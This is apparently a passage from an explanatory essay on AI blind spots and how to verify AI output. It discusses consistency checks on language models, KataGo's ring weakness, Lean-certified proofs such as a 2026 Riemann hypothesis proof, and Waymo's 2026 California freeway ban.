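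Language models do much worse on such checks. Hu and colleagues asked six models from 2025 to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated 180 degrees. In the best case, only 10.6% of the pairs received ratings within three pawns' worth of each other. The models often wrongly declared a rotated position illegal. For one model, only 32 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary ratings to compare, so an average over those pairs would have left out most of its failures.

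Checks based on symmetry would probably miss the ring failure, because a rotated ring is still a ring and a network can misjudge it in the same way in every orientation. Wang and colleagues exposed the failure by comparing open and closed rings, which KataGo should have evaluated almost identically. A useful check therefore has to vary the feature that causes the error, so someone has to suspect that feature first.

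Fixing one inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing every check also doesn't prove that a system is accurate. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks in the table.

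### A proof that a computer can check

Independent verification can establish that an answer is correct, whatever produced it. For example, if a network answers that a path joins two nodes in a graph, it can list the path's edges for a program to check. If it answers that no path exists, it can list every node reachable from the first, and the program can confirm that the list includes the first node but not the second, and that no edge leads from a listed node to an unlisted one. A blind spot might still prevent the network from finding an answer, but the program would reject a wrong one.

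The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 works the same way on a much larger scale. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That is too much for anyone to read carefully, but the theorem's truth does not depend on Claude's reliability or blind spots, because Lean would have rejected any mistaken step. Rubinstein's separate checks also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

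According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this kind of checking lets mathematicians trust AI-generated work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes trust as moving "from the producer to the checker". According to the same article, a person still has to check whether a file assumes extra axioms instead of proving them, contains a placeholder where a proof should be, or hands part of the checking to a larger and less thoroughly tested program. Lean has commands that reveal such assumptions.

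The hardest part to automate is making sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because Lean can confirm a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Loeffler and Stoll wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before anyone had a proof, and they describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Mathematicians can compare a new proof's final theorem with that short statement without reading the millions of lines that prove it.

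Most decisions have no such certificate. Proving that a Go move wins requires an answer to every possible reply, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A self-driving car has to act within seconds in a scene that nobody has described formally.

### Waymo's averages and its construction zones

Waymo's record in 2026 shows that a system can do well on average and still have trouble in unusual scenes. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, reported by Fortune, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

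Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) gives the department's reasons. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem returned. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

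The two findings are compatible because injury crashes per mile mostly reflect ordinary driving, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total. The mileage may also include few closures. If one mile in 100,000 passed an active freeway closure, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 such miles. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over those miles would only show that the failure rate was probably below about one in 900 miles.

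Nobody has shown that an algorithmic blind spot caused these incidents. The cars might have relied on outdated maps or failed to recognise temporary signs, or their planning software might have handled the closures badly. The problem returned after a fix, as KataGo's weakness with rings did, but many kinds of fault can survive a first repair. The incidents also involved changing road conditions rather than an adversary trying to make the cars fail.

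Waymo responded by stopping freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while keeping its cars running on city streets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A company can set this kind of limit without knowing why its cars failed, but it has to recognise in advance which roads to avoid. Freeways are easy to identify on a map, though a new construction zone on a city street may not be.
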